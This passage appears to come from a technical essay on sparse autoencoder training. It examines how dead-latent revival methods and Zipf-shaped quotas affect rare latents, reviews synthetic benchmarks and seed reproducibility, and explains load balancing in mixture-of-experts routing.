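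Overcomplete, a software library for training SAEs, offers a cruder version. The Kempner Institute's guide, *Handling Dead Codes in SAEs*, treats a latent as dead if it did not fire in the current batch. It averages the pre-activations over the batch and the dictionary, counting only those of dead latents, and subtracts 0.001 times this average from the loss, which pushes the dead latents' pre-activations up.

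This is the single-batch count that Chaudhry and colleagues warn against. The shifted Zipf example has 32,768 latents, none of them dead. If firings are independent, about 16% of these latents would be silent on average in a batch of 8,192 tokens, and 69% in a batch of 1,024. Clustered firings would raise both figures. The nudge would therefore act on thousands of working latents at every step, and most often on the rarest.

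The small coefficient limits the damage. The guide warns that reviving latents can merely create "dense" noise, and it suggests reducing the coefficient to zero once dictionary use has stabilised. Rare latents could then return to their own frequencies, but the guide's example code keeps the coefficient constant.

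## Does it help to build a long tail into training?

Group Bias Adaptation limits how often a latent fires but allows it to fire less often than that. In 2024, Ayonrinde instead fixed the number of tokens on which each latent fires, using quotas that follow a Zipf curve. The quotas range from many tokens for common latents to few for rare ones, and no latent can die as long as its quota is at least one.

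### Three ways to spend a budget

Ayonrinde treats sparsity as a matching problem. A batch has B tokens, the dictionary has F latents, and the SAE may make at most M matches, each match being a latent that fires on a token. Finding the matches with the lowest reconstruction error would take far too long, so he assumes that the largest pre-activations matter most. This is reasonable because each decoder direction has length 1, so the size of a latent's contribution to the reconstruction equals its activation. He accepts that some small activations could be important.

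With three tokens, six latents and a budget of six matches, there are three ways to choose:

- TopK gives each token its two highest latents. Some latents may get no tokens.
- Feature Choice gives each latent the one token on which its pre-activation is highest. Some tokens may get no latents.
- Mutual Choice takes the six largest of the 18 pre-activations, wherever they occur.

Mutual Choice is almost the same as BatchTopK, and both let difficult tokens use more latents. One SAE in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* used a single latent on some tokens and more than 80 on others. Latents still compete under both methods, so some can die, and BatchTopK keeps AuxK to prevent this. Feature Choice ranks each latent's pre-activations across tokens separately, so a latent can't lose its place to one with stronger activations.

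Feature Choice needs a quota for each latent. The simplest quota is M/F for all of them. Ayonrinde prefers quotas proportional to 1/(i + β), where i is the latent's frequency rank and β is about 6.8, as in the curve he fitted to existing SAEs.

### Training latents before they die

Ayonrinde also uses the curve to identify the "dying" latents described earlier, and adds an auxiliary loss that trains them to reconstruct the SAE's error, as AuxK does with dead latents. He hopes this will keep latents from dying and support those that AuxK has recently revived.

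This loss acts on latents that fire much more often than those AuxK acts on. In his largest dictionary, which has 24,576 latents with 0.8% active per token, the curve predicts that the rarest quarter fire on 0.10% to 0.13% of tokens. A latent in that quarter counts as dying if it fires at less than 60% of its predicted frequency, which is about 0.06% to 0.08% of tokens. This threshold is thousands of times AuxK's usual floor of 10⁻⁷.

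Templeton and colleagues found a rule for Claude that implies a dictionary of this size should have latents for concepts that appear in as few as 0.004% of tokens. A correct latent for such a concept would count as dying as long as it stayed correct, and the loss would keep training it on unrelated errors. The damage might be small, since the latent also gets an ordinary gradient whenever it fires, but nobody seems to have measured it.

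### Results on GPT-2 small

Ayonrinde trained SAEs on layer 6 of GPT-2 small, with dictionaries of 3,072 to 24,576 latents and batches of 1,536 tokens. Training began with Mutual Choice and both auxiliary losses. In an optional second phase, the SAE was fine-tuned with Feature Choice and without the auxiliary loss for inactive latents. Runs lasted 10,000 steps or until convergence. At that batch size, 10,000 steps cover only about 15 million tokens, so a concept with a frequency of 10⁻⁶ would appear about 15 times.

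The main metric was loss recovered, which measures how well the language model still predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the model's activations. Mutual Choice and Feature Choice both did better than TopK at the same sparsity.

Feature Choice left no latents dead. But in a dictionary of about 6,000 latents, TopK also had 0.0% dead, compared with 9.0% for a standard ReLU SAE. Ayonrinde also reports no dead latents in dictionaries of 16 million and 34 million latents, which are far larger than those in the set-up he describes.

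The count of zero dead latents follows from the rule, so it doesn't measure whether the latents represent concepts. Every latent has to fire in every batch, even if the batch contains nothing it represents, so a dictionary of random directions would also have no dead latents. Live latents can also be redundant. Ayonrinde describes a failure he calls "dictionary collapse", in which many decoder directions line up with each other, and he added two additional losses to his largest runs to discourage it.

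### Does beating uniform quotas support Zipf?

Zipf quotas beat uniform ones by more than 10% in loss recovered. Ayonrinde takes this as further evidence that natural features don't all occur equally often. I would be surprised if they did. A gap this large is good evidence against uniform quotas, but much weaker evidence for a Zipf distribution.

Equal quotas prevent any latent from firing on more than 0.8% of tokens, so the SAE can't have the dense latents that seem necessary for language models. Any distribution that lets a few latents fire on most tokens might close much of the gap. Loss recovered depends mostly on common latents, too. Under the Zipf quotas, before rounding, the 1,000 most frequent latents get 61% of all matches and the rarer half of the dictionary gets 8.5%. A log-normal distribution with similar quotas for the more common half might work just as well.

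The training order may also have favoured the Zipf version. Feature Choice starts from an SAE already trained with Mutual Choice, whose feature frequencies are probably long-tailed. If the uniform version started from the same SAE, its quotas would have changed the latents much more than the Zipf quotas did.

The reasoning behind the curve is partly circular, since Ayonrinde fitted it to SAEs that Gao and colleagues had trained with AuxK. The circularity probably matters little for the middle of the curve, because AuxK acts only on latents that have been silent for millions of tokens. It matters more for the tail, where revived latents are likely to end up.

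Even before training, SAE feature frequencies follow a Zipf curve up to about rank 3,000, compared with about rank 24,000 after training. Random encoder weights therefore produce some of the shape, perhaps through the constant shifts that Simon and colleagues describe, so a good fit among the most frequent features is not evidence about concepts.

A stronger test would be to compare Zipf quotas with log-normal ones, or with quotas set to each latent's frequency at the end of the Mutual Choice phase. Quotas that match the true distribution of concept frequencies might still be wrong, because in the scaling model of Michaud and colleagues the best latent frequencies can be much flatter than the concept frequencies.

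### How rare can a latent be?

In the dictionary of 24,576 latents, 0.8% sparsity means about 197 active latents per token, or 302,000 matches in a batch of 1,536 tokens. Uniform quotas give each latent 12 tokens. The table shows the quotas under the Zipf curve. Ayonrinde's algorithm rounds each quota down and limits it to a maximum, assumed here to be the whole batch.

| Rank of latent | Quota from the curve | Quota after rounding and limit | Share of tokens |
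| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4,767 | 1,536 | 100% |
| 100 | 348.2 | 348 | 23% |
| 1,000 | 36.9 | 36 | 2.3% |
| 10,000 | 3.7 | 3 | 0.20% |
| 24,576 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.065% |

The 17 most frequent latents would have to fire on every token. The algorithm doesn't reassign the matches it cuts, so about a tenth of the budget goes unused.

At the other end, nearly a quarter of the dictionary gets one token per batch, a frequency of 0.065%. That is too high for many concepts. One of the most interpretable latents in *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, for a raised diaphragm, fired on 0.03% of samples. If its concept is that rare, a quota of 0.065% would make at least half of its firings mistakes. For a concept with a frequency of 10⁻⁵, at least 98% would be mistakes. Many of these firings would be weak, so a threshold could remove some of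 them after training, but they would already have affected the latent's weights.

Ayonrinde says batches must be large enough for each latent to fire every few batches, and he enlarges them with gradient accumulation, which adds up gradients from several small batches before updating the weights. Latents would normally still choose their tokens within each small batch, so accumulation alone doesn't change the quotas.

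A truly larger batch wouldn't make the rarest latents rarer either. Without rounding, the curve gives the last latent a frequency of 0.098%, which is higher than 0.065%. At this sparsity, the curve and the number of active latents limit how rare a latent can be.

Batch size becomes the main limit when fewer latents are active. With 32 active latents per token instead of 197, the curve gives the last latent a frequency of 0.016%. In a batch of 1,536 tokens, the quotas for about 75% of the dictionary would round down to zero, and the rule would kill those latents instead of keeping them alive. Avoiding this requires a batch of about 6,200 tokens. A dictionary of 34 million latents with 300 active per token would need about 1.7 million tokens per batch.

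### Exact quotas and random batches

Fixed quotas cause mistakes even if they match the true frequencies exactly. Suppose a concept appears once per batch on average. If its occurrences are independent, 37% of batches don't contain it, and its latent has to fire on something else. Other batches contain it twice or more, and the latent misses the extra occurrences.

If the quota m equals the average number of occurrences, the share of firings that must be mistakes is e⁻ᵐmᵐ/m!, which is the Poisson probability of exactly m occurrences.

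| Quota per batch | Firings that must be mistakes |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 37% |
| 2 | 27% |
| 12 | 11% |
| 100 | 4% |

The share of missed occurrences is the same. Larger batches help here because every quota grows with the batch. With 15,360 tokens, the rarest latents would get 15 tokens each, and the unavoidable share of mistakes would fall to about 10%. TopK and Mutual Choice don't have this problem because they let a latent's count vary from batch to batch.

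### What later work kept

Researchers have largely kept the flexible budget and dropped the Zipf quotas. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes Feature Choice as enforcing uniform use of latents and doesn't mention the Zipf version. *AdaptiveK* (2025) estimates each input's complexity and sets the number of active latents accordingly, while *SoftSAE* (2026) learns that number during training. Zhuo and colleagues fix a total of 360 active latents per token, which the model divides among 36 layers. None of these methods controls how often a particular latent fires, and nobody appears to have repeated the comparison between Zipf and uniform quotas.

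Zhuo and colleagues also found that batch-wide budgets cause a problem, mainly for rare latents. After training, an SAE normally has to process text without a large mixed batch, so a threshold replaces the batch-wide choice. When they gave each latent in a BatchTopK version of their transcoder its own threshold, the average number of active latents fell from 360 to 289, and the unexplained variance rose from 27.0% to 29.0%.

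Each latent's threshold is its smallest surviving activation in a batch, averaged over the batches in which it fired. If a latent never fires more than once per batch, its smallest activation is its only one, so the threshold equals its average activation and blocks roughly half of its correct firings. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* uses one threshold for all latents, which avoids this bias. Feature Choice also needs a threshold for single inputs, and with one it no longer guarantees that every latent fires.

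Oozeer, Prakash and colleagues (2025) take the opposite view of rare latents in *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs*. They worry that under BatchTopK, latents that fire rarely but strongly crowd out more useful ones. Their method scores every latent over the batch, and only the highest-scoring ones can be selected. Two of their four scoring rules favour latents that fire often.

On Pythia 160M, those two rules produced two to three times as many dense latents as BatchTopK. They also reduced absorption and improved classification from a few latents, while BatchTopK had the best balance of reconstruction and interpretability. On synthetic data, BatchTopK explained about 99% of the variance and the new method did much worse, which Oozeer and colleagues attribute to unstable training. The Pythia results suggest that some common measures of SAE quality can improve when rare latents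 have less chance to fire, so those measures are a poor guide to whether an SAE has kept its long tail of rare latents.

Other recent methods are designed to learn rare concepts without prescribing frequencies. The method of Vafaii and colleagues, described earlier, speeds up the learning of rare latents without making them fire more often. On Gemma 2 2B, with 524,000 latents, it matched public JumpReLU SAEs on concept classification after about 6 million training tokens, whereas the public SAEs were trained on 8 billion. But a concept with a frequency of 10⁻⁶ would appear only about six times in 6 million tokens, so this result mostly concerns common concepts.

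In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) replaced the encoder with a separate search for the best latents on each input. They tested this method on synthetic data with up to 12,288 concepts, whose frequencies ranged from equal to Zipf-distributed with an exponent of 1. Ordinary SAEs recovered far fewer concepts as the dictionary grew and the tail lengthened, while the new method recovered nearly all of them in every setting, without quotas or information about the frequencies. The tail was fairly short, though, since even the rarest concept would have appeared in roughly 500 of the million training inputs.

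## What happens when the true frequencies are known?

Synthetic data give the most direct test of whether latents fire as often as they should. The experimenter chooses each concept's direction and frequency, generates activations from them and trains an SAE on those activations. The experimenter can then compare each latent's direction and firing frequency with those chosen for its concept.

### How SynthSAEBench generates its data

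Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built *SynthSAEBench* as a standard data set of this kind, with 16,384 concepts in 768 dimensions. It generates each activation vector in four steps:

1. Draw a normally distributed number gᵢ for each concept. The numbers are slightly correlated, so some concepts tend to occur together.
2. Switch concept i on if gᵢ exceeds Φ⁻¹(1 − pᵢ), where pᵢ is its chosen frequency. This happens on a fraction pᵢ of inputs, whatever the correlations.
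3. Apply a hierarchy. There are 128 trees containing 10,880 of the concepts, and a concept in a tree can occur only with its parent, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". Two children of the same parent never occur together.
4. Multiply the direction of each active concept by a random strength, typically 4 to 5, and add up the results.

The hierarchy would make child concepts rarer than intended, so the generator raises their probabilities in step 2 to compensate, at least approximately.

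By default, the frequencies follow a Zipf curve with an exponent of 0.5, scaled to run from 40% down to 0.05%. An average input contains 34 of the 16,384 concepts, so the mean frequency is 0.21%. The rarest concept is about four times rarer than that and occurs roughly 100,000 times in the recommended 200 million training inputs. AuxK's usual floor of 10⁻⁷ is 5,000 times lower than the rarest concept's frequency. The default benchmark therefore tests how uneven frequencies affect SAEs, but it contains no concepts rare enough for AuxK to misclassify their latents as dead.

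The recommended SAE has 4,096 latents, deliberately fewer than there are concepts. One metric pairs latents with concepts one to one and averages the cosine similarity of their directions. Another treats each latent as a detector for the concept closest to it in direction, and computes precision, recall and F1. The benchmark also reports explained variance, the number of dead latents and the share of latents that track different concepts.

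### Which designs recover which concepts

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five SAE designs at L0 values from 15 to 45, including two not yet described here, Matryoshka and matching pursuit SAEs. A Matryoshka SAE is trained to reconstruct each input four times, using the first 128 latents, the first 512, the first 2,048 and all 4,096, which pushes common and general concepts into the early latents. A matching pursuit SAE replaces the encoder with a procedure that repeatedly picks the latent that best matches the remaining error and subtracts that latent's contribution.

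Matryoshka SAEs recovered concepts best, with F1 peaking at about 0.88, but they reconstructed the inputs poorly. Matching pursuit had the best reconstruction but scored poorly on both direction and F1. JumpReLU and BatchTopK fell in between, with similar results. No SAE matched simple classifiers trained with the true labels, which reached a mean F1 of 0.97 on the 4,096 most common concepts. The activations therefore contain enough information to detect these concepts, but the SAEs fail to extract it.

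As in the earlier first-letter experiments, a higher L0 raised recall and lowered precision, so latents fired more often relative to their concepts.

These scores are averages over latents, so they don't show how recovery depends on frequency. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) plotted recovery against true frequency on their own synthetic data. The data had 3,200 concepts in 100 dimensions, with frequencies spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 6.3% to 0.0003%. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, both matching the data. TopK recovered 43% of the concepts, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7% to 9%. Almost all of these were among the most common concepts, although Matryoshka did slightly better than the others at intermediate frequencies and missed some of the most common ones.

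The frequency range shows why missing the rarest concepts hardly affects the reconstruction loss. If TopK recovered exactly the most common 43% of concepts, its cutoff would be a frequency of about 0.09%. The other 57% of concepts would account for only 1.4% of all occurrences, or about 0.3 of the 20 concepts in an average input. For the designs that recovered about 8% of concepts, the cutoff would be a frequency near 3%, and the missing concepts would account for almost half of all occurrences. Yet all four designs explained about 71% of the variance.

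When all concepts had the same frequency of 0.6%, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, but the other three designs still recovered almost none, so a long tail is not the only obstacle.

The ranking of designs is unsettled too. Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four designs on *SynthSAEBench*, using their own training settings. They measured each concept's cosine similarity to its closest latent and averaged the results.

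| Design | k = 20 | k = 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TopK | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| JumpReLU | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| BatchTopK | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| Matryoshka | 0.31 | 0.38 |

Matryoshka ranks last here but ranked first in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's results, which did not include TopK. The metrics differ somewhat, but a complete reversal suggests that training settings matter at least as much as the design.

The table also shows that latents can learn good directions and still fire at the wrong frequencies. Every design learned better directions at k = 100 than at k = 20, even though an average input contains only 34 concepts. With 100 firings per input, the latents' frequencies add up to about three times the total for all the concepts, so many of the firings must be mistakes.

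### Latents that only look dead

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso counted dead latents over a million inputs. The increase at L0 = 15 mentioned earlier was much larger for Matryoshka SAEs than for BatchTopK SAEs.

The benchmark's frequencies support the view that these barely active latents reflect poor solutions. Its rarest concept occurs about 500 times in a million inputs, so a latent that correctly represented any of its concepts would almost certainly fire in the window. In a language model, latents that fire this rarely might represent rare concepts, but the benchmark has no concepts that rare.

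Standard AuxK works poorly for Matryoshka SAEs because it trains all dead latents on the error of the full SAE. A dead latent among the first 128 has to help reconstruct the much larger error that remains when only those 128 are used. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore gave each nested group its own auxiliary loss, based on that group's error. This reduced the number of dead latents and improved the SAEs overall, especially at low L0, but some latents still died.

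That result is good evidence that the target of an auxiliary loss matters, but it doesn't show whether the revived latents learned rare or common concepts, because the scores are again averages.

Matching pursuit had no dead latents in any setting, even though it recovered concepts poorly. Increasing the L1 penalty gradually at the start of training also avoided them. Korznikov and colleagues likewise found few dead latents when they fixed the decoder directions of an SAE on Gemma 2 2B at random values and trained only the rest. In that SAE, 0.5% of latents were dead (frequency below 10⁻⁶), compared with 0.1% in a fully trained one.

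### Correct directions, wrong frequencies

A latent can have the right direction and still fire on the wrong inputs, because an SAE's encoder selects the active latents in a single step. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) prove in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that a linear encoder followed by a ReLU cannot always select the correct latents if there are more concepts than dimensions and two or more concepts can occur together.

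Suppose, for contradiction, that the encoder gives the correct output for every concept alone and every pair. When concept j occurs alone, it must not raise the pre-activation of latent i above zero. When i and j occur together, their effects on latent i add up, and the total is correct only if j contributes zero. Each concept must then affect only its own latent. For N concepts this requires N independent responses, but a linear map from M < N dimensions can produce at most M.

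Sparse coding avoids this limit by searching for the best set of active latents separately for each input. O'Neill and colleagues compared it with SAEs on 8-dimensional data built from 16 concepts, with three concepts active at a time. They then changed the concept frequencies from equal to Zipf-distributed with an exponent of 1. When the methods had to learn both the directions and the activations, this change lowered the correlation with the true activations from 0.7–0.8 to 0.5–0.6. Dictionary learning became more volatile for every method, most of all for sparse coding. Sparse coding still did best, but by a smaller margin.

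With only 16 concepts, even the rarest was fairly common. The Zipf weights also made rare concepts weaker when they occurred, so the experiment can't separate the effect of rarity from that of weakness.

In the synthetic tests described earlier, Choi and colleagues varied frequency without changing strength and used far more concepts. The table gives the average cosine similarity between learned and true directions for two standard designs. Unrelated random directions would have a similarity of about 0.15 at most.

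| Concepts | Design | Equal frequencies | Zipf, s = 0.5 | Zipf, s = 0.7 | Zipf, s = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3,072 | ReLU | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| 3,072 | TopK | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| 12,288 | ReLU | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| 12,288 | TopK | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.36 |

With 3,072 concepts, a longer tail makes recovery worse, and much worse for ReLU. With 12,288, TopK does better as the tail lengthens, probably because it can learn the common concepts and ignore the rest, whereas equal frequencies leave it with too many equally important concepts to separate.

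One of these SAEs had nearly perfect directions but the wrong frequencies. The ReLU SAE with 3,072 latents and s = 0.5 had an average similarity of 0.97, yet an average of 113 latents fired on each input, while the average input contained only 60 concepts. With one latent per concept, latents fired on average 1.9 times as often as concepts occurred. When Choi and colleagues kept the same directions but searched for the best activations on each input, the average number of active latents fell to 70. This SAE used no auxiliary loss, so its excess firings came from the encoder and the sparsity setting. Any test of whether revival methods distort frequencies has to allow for errors that arise without those methods.

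### An experiment that would settle the question

An experimenter could test whether revival methods distort firing frequencies by training SAEs with no revival, resampling, AuxK with several windows, and bias adaptation, while holding the data, the SAE design and L0 fixed. After training, the experimenter would match latents to concepts and plot each recovered latent's firing frequency against the true frequency of its concept. If a revival method caused no distortion, its plot would look the same as the plot for no revival.

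The default settings of *SynthSAEBench* would not work, because their tail does not extend below the frequency at which a correct latent fires once per window. Shortening the window would take less compute than using extremely rare concepts. With a window of 100,000 inputs, that frequency is 10⁻⁵, so concepts with frequencies down to 10⁻⁶ would be enough. In batches of 1,024, the rarest concept would appear about every 980 steps, similar to the 760 steps in the earlier AuxK example. It would occur 1,000 times in a billion inputs, which the generator can produce in just under an hour on one GPU.

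The SAE would also need about as many latents as concepts, or it could miss the rare ones for lack of room. In *Position*, for example, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) divided 800 concepts into ten clusters of 80, with Zipf frequencies, and trained a TopK SAE with only 80 latents. The number of latents per cluster was roughly proportional to the cluster's frequency to the power 1.4. By that formula, the most common cluster supplies 34% of inputs but gets 47% of the latents, while the rarest supplies 3.4% and gets 1.9%, or one or two latents for its 80 concepts.

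For each band of true frequency, three results would matter:

- **The share of concepts recovered.** If a method destroys most rare latents, the few survivors may still have accurate frequencies, so a plot of recovered concepts alone could look fine.
- **The ratio of learned to true frequency.** If AuxK recruits correct rare latents for other work, the ratio should rise above 1 mainly below 10⁻⁵, and the point where it rises should move when the window changes.
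- **Precision and recall.** A latent that misses half of its concept's occurrences and makes up the number with mistakes has the right frequency but is a poor detector.

A second version would start every SAE from the true directions, with an encoder already trained to detect them, and then continue training with each method. This would isolate any damage caused by revival. In ordinary runs, revival may also help an SAE find a concept before damaging the latent for it.

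No published study appears to have run either version. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso came closest by comparing two auxiliary losses at the same L0, but they did not compare learned frequencies with true ones. Choi and colleagues varied the tail but kept the AuxK settings fixed. Korznikov and colleagues broke recovery down by frequency but compared designs, not revival methods. Chen and colleagues varied the target firing rate in their resonance experiment, but all concepts in it were equally common. The synthetic tests of mean-centring counted dead latents.

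### Substitutes for real models

Real concepts may not be single directions, as synthetic ones are by construction, so the result would need checking on language models. The check could use concepts that are easy to count, such as the one-word names that Templeton and colleagues searched for. A researcher could train several SAEs with different revival methods, find the latent for each name and compare its firing frequency with how often the name appears in the data.

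The main difficulty is that low frequencies take a lot of text to measure. Measuring a frequency of 10⁻⁷ to within about 10% takes roughly 100 occurrences, or a billion tokens. Name counts also miss text that describes a place without naming it. Comparing SAEs with each other partly avoids this problem, because the same error affects all of them.

Another option is to train several SAEs from different random seeds and check whether they learn the same latents. Song and colleagues did this for TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on Pythia 160M and sorted the matched pairs of latents by firing frequency.

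| Firings per million tokens | Latents | Average cosine similarity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4–54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700–592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

Rare latents are clearly less reproducible. Repeating the comparison with different revival methods would show whether agreement among the rarest latents depends on the method. Some evidence suggests that agreement is a reasonable stand-in for accuracy. In the synthetic tests by Choi and colleagues, agreement between seeds correlated with recovery of the true directions (r = 0.90) and activations (r = 0.99). But each data point was a whole dictionary, so the correlations may not hold within a frequency band.

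SAEs trained with different seeds can disagree even when their latents are right. When Song and colleagues gave an SAE twice as many latents as there were concepts, it matched the true directions with a score of 0.95, but the agreement between seeds was only 0.77. With spare latents, each run can learn a different set of good matches.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found a related effect in 96 TopK SAEs trained on GPT-2. They called a latent unstable if at most 5% of the other runs had a similar one. Unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for those that reappeared in at least 95% of runs. Removing the unstable latents had little effect on reconstruction or on the language model's predictions. But the unstable latents from different runs spanned much the same subspace, so the runs seem to have divided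 the same region into different latents.

Frequency also explains only part of the variation in stability. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used statistics from a single run to predict which latents would reappear in other runs. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, firing frequency alone scored 0.61, while six statistics together scored 0.87. A comparison of revival methods would therefore need to match latents on more than frequency.

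High agreement between seeds can also be misleading. AuxK might train dead latents on the same recurring errors in every run, which would make the SAEs more alike without making their latents more accurate. Comparing seeds could show that a revival method makes rare latents less stable, but testing whether those latents fire too often requires concepts with known frequencies.

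## How do mixture-of-experts models keep every expert in use?

An expert that receives no tokens gets no gradient, so a mixture-of-experts layer can lose units just as a TopK SAE can. The mixture-of-experts layer has far fewer and much larger units, so a dead one wastes more but is easier to notice. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight language model from DeepSeek (2026), chooses six of 384 experts for each token in most layers, so the average expert processes 1.6% of tokens. In its largest training batches, of 94.4 million tokens, that is about 1.5 million tokens per step. Trainers can therefore spot an idle expert after a single step, without the long windows needed for rare SAE latents.

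### How routing collapses

For each token, a typical layer works as follows:

1. The router multiplies the token's activation vector x by a matrix with one row wᵢ per expert.
2. A sigmoid or softmax function turns each result into a score sᵢ between 0 and 1.
3. The k experts with the highest scores process the token.
4. The layer adds up their outputs, weighting each by its score. Many models also add the output of a shared expert that processes every token.

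Only the experts selected for a token receive a gradient from it. *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (Hernanz, 2026) points out that the router learns only through the weights of those experts. Suppose the random starting weights give one expert slightly higher scores than the rest. That expert processes more tokens, so it improves faster. The router can then lower the loss by raising that expert's scores, which brings it still more tokens. Researchers call this routing collapse. The Kempner Institute's *Aux loss and balancing*, a guide to its training code, calls the experts left without tokens "dead parameters".

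Balancing methods can fail in large models. Hernanz collects several cases from developers' reports. In preliminary runs of Laguna M.1, experts collapsed in one layer after another, starting at about 450 billion tokens, until training diverged. In Nemotron 3 Ultra, the busiest expert in the first mixture-of-experts layer received 4.8 times its fair share of tokens early in training and about 12 times by 12 trillion tokens. In the median layer, the ratio stayed near 1.2.

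### Wasted parameters and slow hardware

*Demons in the Detail* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons to balance the load across experts. Rarely used experts waste parameters, and uneven loads slow the model down, because large models spread their experts over many devices and each step has to wait for the busiest one. If eight devices hold one expert each and one expert gets three times its fair share, the step takes three times as long as it would with equal loads, and the other devices are idle for about three quarters of that time.

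These problems require balance over different stretches of data. An expert that is idle in one batch may be busy in the next, so its parameters are wasted only if it is rarely used over many batches. Speed, however, depends on the load within each computation step.

Engineers can also reduce the slowdown from overloaded experts without changing the router's choices much. One method caps how many tokens an expert accepts. A common cap is twice the fair share, but *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) explains that this leaves at least half of the capacity unused and still allows overflow. DeepSeek-V3 instead copies busy experts onto several devices when the model is in use, according to Li (2026) in *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models*. Neither method helps an expert that the router never selects.

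### The load-balancing loss

The traditional remedy adds a term to the training loss:

α N Σ fᵢPᵢ

N is the number of experts, and α sets the strength of the loss. The load fᵢ is the share of all selections in a batch that go to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability the router gives expert i. Each sums to 1 over the experts. The load is computed from counts, so it has no useful gradient, and training treats it as a constant. The gradient flows through Pᵢ, and training lowers Pᵢ faster for experts with a higher load.

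The usual argument that this favours equal loads assumes that Pᵢ equals fᵢ. The term is then αNΣfᵢ², and because the loads add up to 1,

NΣfᵢ² = 1 + NΣ(fᵢ − 1/N)²

The sum on the right is zero only if every expert has a load of 1/N, so equal shares give the minimum.

The table shows an example with four experts, leaving out α. The last column is the gradient on each expert's score before the softmax, up to a constant factor, for a token whose probabilities match the averages. Each entry equals Pᵢ(Nfᵢ − 1.25), where 1.25 is the total loss.

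| Expert | fᵢ | Pᵢ | N fᵢPᵢ | Gradient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.80 | +0.300 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.30 | −0.075 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.09 | −0.098 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.06 | −0.128 |

Gradient descent lowers A's score and raises the others, D's the most. B's score rises even though B already has exactly its fair share.

The real loss can be lower for uneven loads than for equal ones, because Pᵢ and fᵢ can differ. Suppose A's probability is just above 25% on 40% of tokens and zero on the rest, and the other three experts share the remaining probability almost equally. With one expert per token, A gets 40% of tokens and the others get 20% each. But A's average probability is only 10%, compared with 30% for each of the others, so the loss is 0.88, while perfect balance gives 1. Su (2026) makes a related criticism in *MoE World Tour*, that the gradient is only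 a substitute for the true one and may have side effects beyond balancing.

The strength α is also hard to choose. *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tried values from 0 to 0.01. Low values led to routing collapse, while high values made the language model noticeably worse because the balancing gradient interferes with the gradient for predicting text.

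### Balancing with biases

Wang and colleagues therefore removed the loss and gave each expert a bias bᵢ. The router selects the k experts with the highest sᵢ + bᵢ but still weights their outputs by sᵢ alone. After each batch, every bias moves by a fixed step u:

bᵢ ← bᵢ + u · sign(average load − load of expert i)

One method lowers the routing bias of overloaded experts and raises it for underloaded ones, without using gradients. DeepSeek-V3 adopted this method, which closely resembles Group Bias Adaptation in SAEs.

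Suppose a batch has eight tokens and each goes to one of four experts, so the fair load is two. At first A gets five tokens, B two, C one and D none. Of A's five tokens, one has a score for A that is 0.08 above its score for D. Another has a gap of 0.15 between A and D, and a third has a gap of 0.15 between A and C. All other gaps are larger than 0.2. With u = 0.05 and the same tokens each time, the updates go as follows:

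| | A | B | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Load with all biases at 0 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Biases after one update | −0.05 | 0 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| New load | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Biases after two updates | −0.10 | 0 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| New load | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The first update narrows the gap between A and D by 0.10, which moves one token from A to D. The second narrows it by another 0.10 and moves two more. All loads now equal the average, so a third update changes nothing. The router still gives A the highest score on the three tokens that moved, but adding the biases ranks D above A.

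### How the two methods compare

Wang and colleagues trained models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters using each method. They measured imbalance with MaxVio, which is the busiest expert's load above its fair share, divided by that share and averaged over layers. Lower perplexity means a model predicts text better.

| Parameters | Method | Perplexity | MaxVio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 billion | Loss, α = 0.001 | 9.56 | 0.72 |
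| 1 billion | Bias | 9.50 | 0.04 |
| 3 billion | Loss, α = 0.001 | 7.97 | 0.52 |
| 3 billion | Bias | 7.92 | 0.04 |

The bias method balances much better here, but its advantage in perplexity is small and may not come from removing the loss. Wang and colleagues compute the loss on one sequence at a time but adjust the biases using the load over a whole batch. When Qiu and colleagues measured the load over 512 sequences for both methods, the model trained with the loss had the lower perplexity (8.04 versus 8.08). However, one model used softmax scores and the other sigmoid, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing the loss either.

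The details of the bias update matter less. With the 1-billion-parameter model, a step of 0.0001 balanced the load slowly at the start and a step of 0.01 made the biases fluctuate later, so Wang and colleagues chose 0.001. Making each step proportional to the load error lowered MaxVio from 0.044 to between 0.028 and 0.040, but raised perplexity from 9.50 to between 9.51 and 9.53. Multiplying the scores by the biases, instead of adding the biases to them, gave a perplexity of 9.52 to 9.54 and no clear gain in balance.

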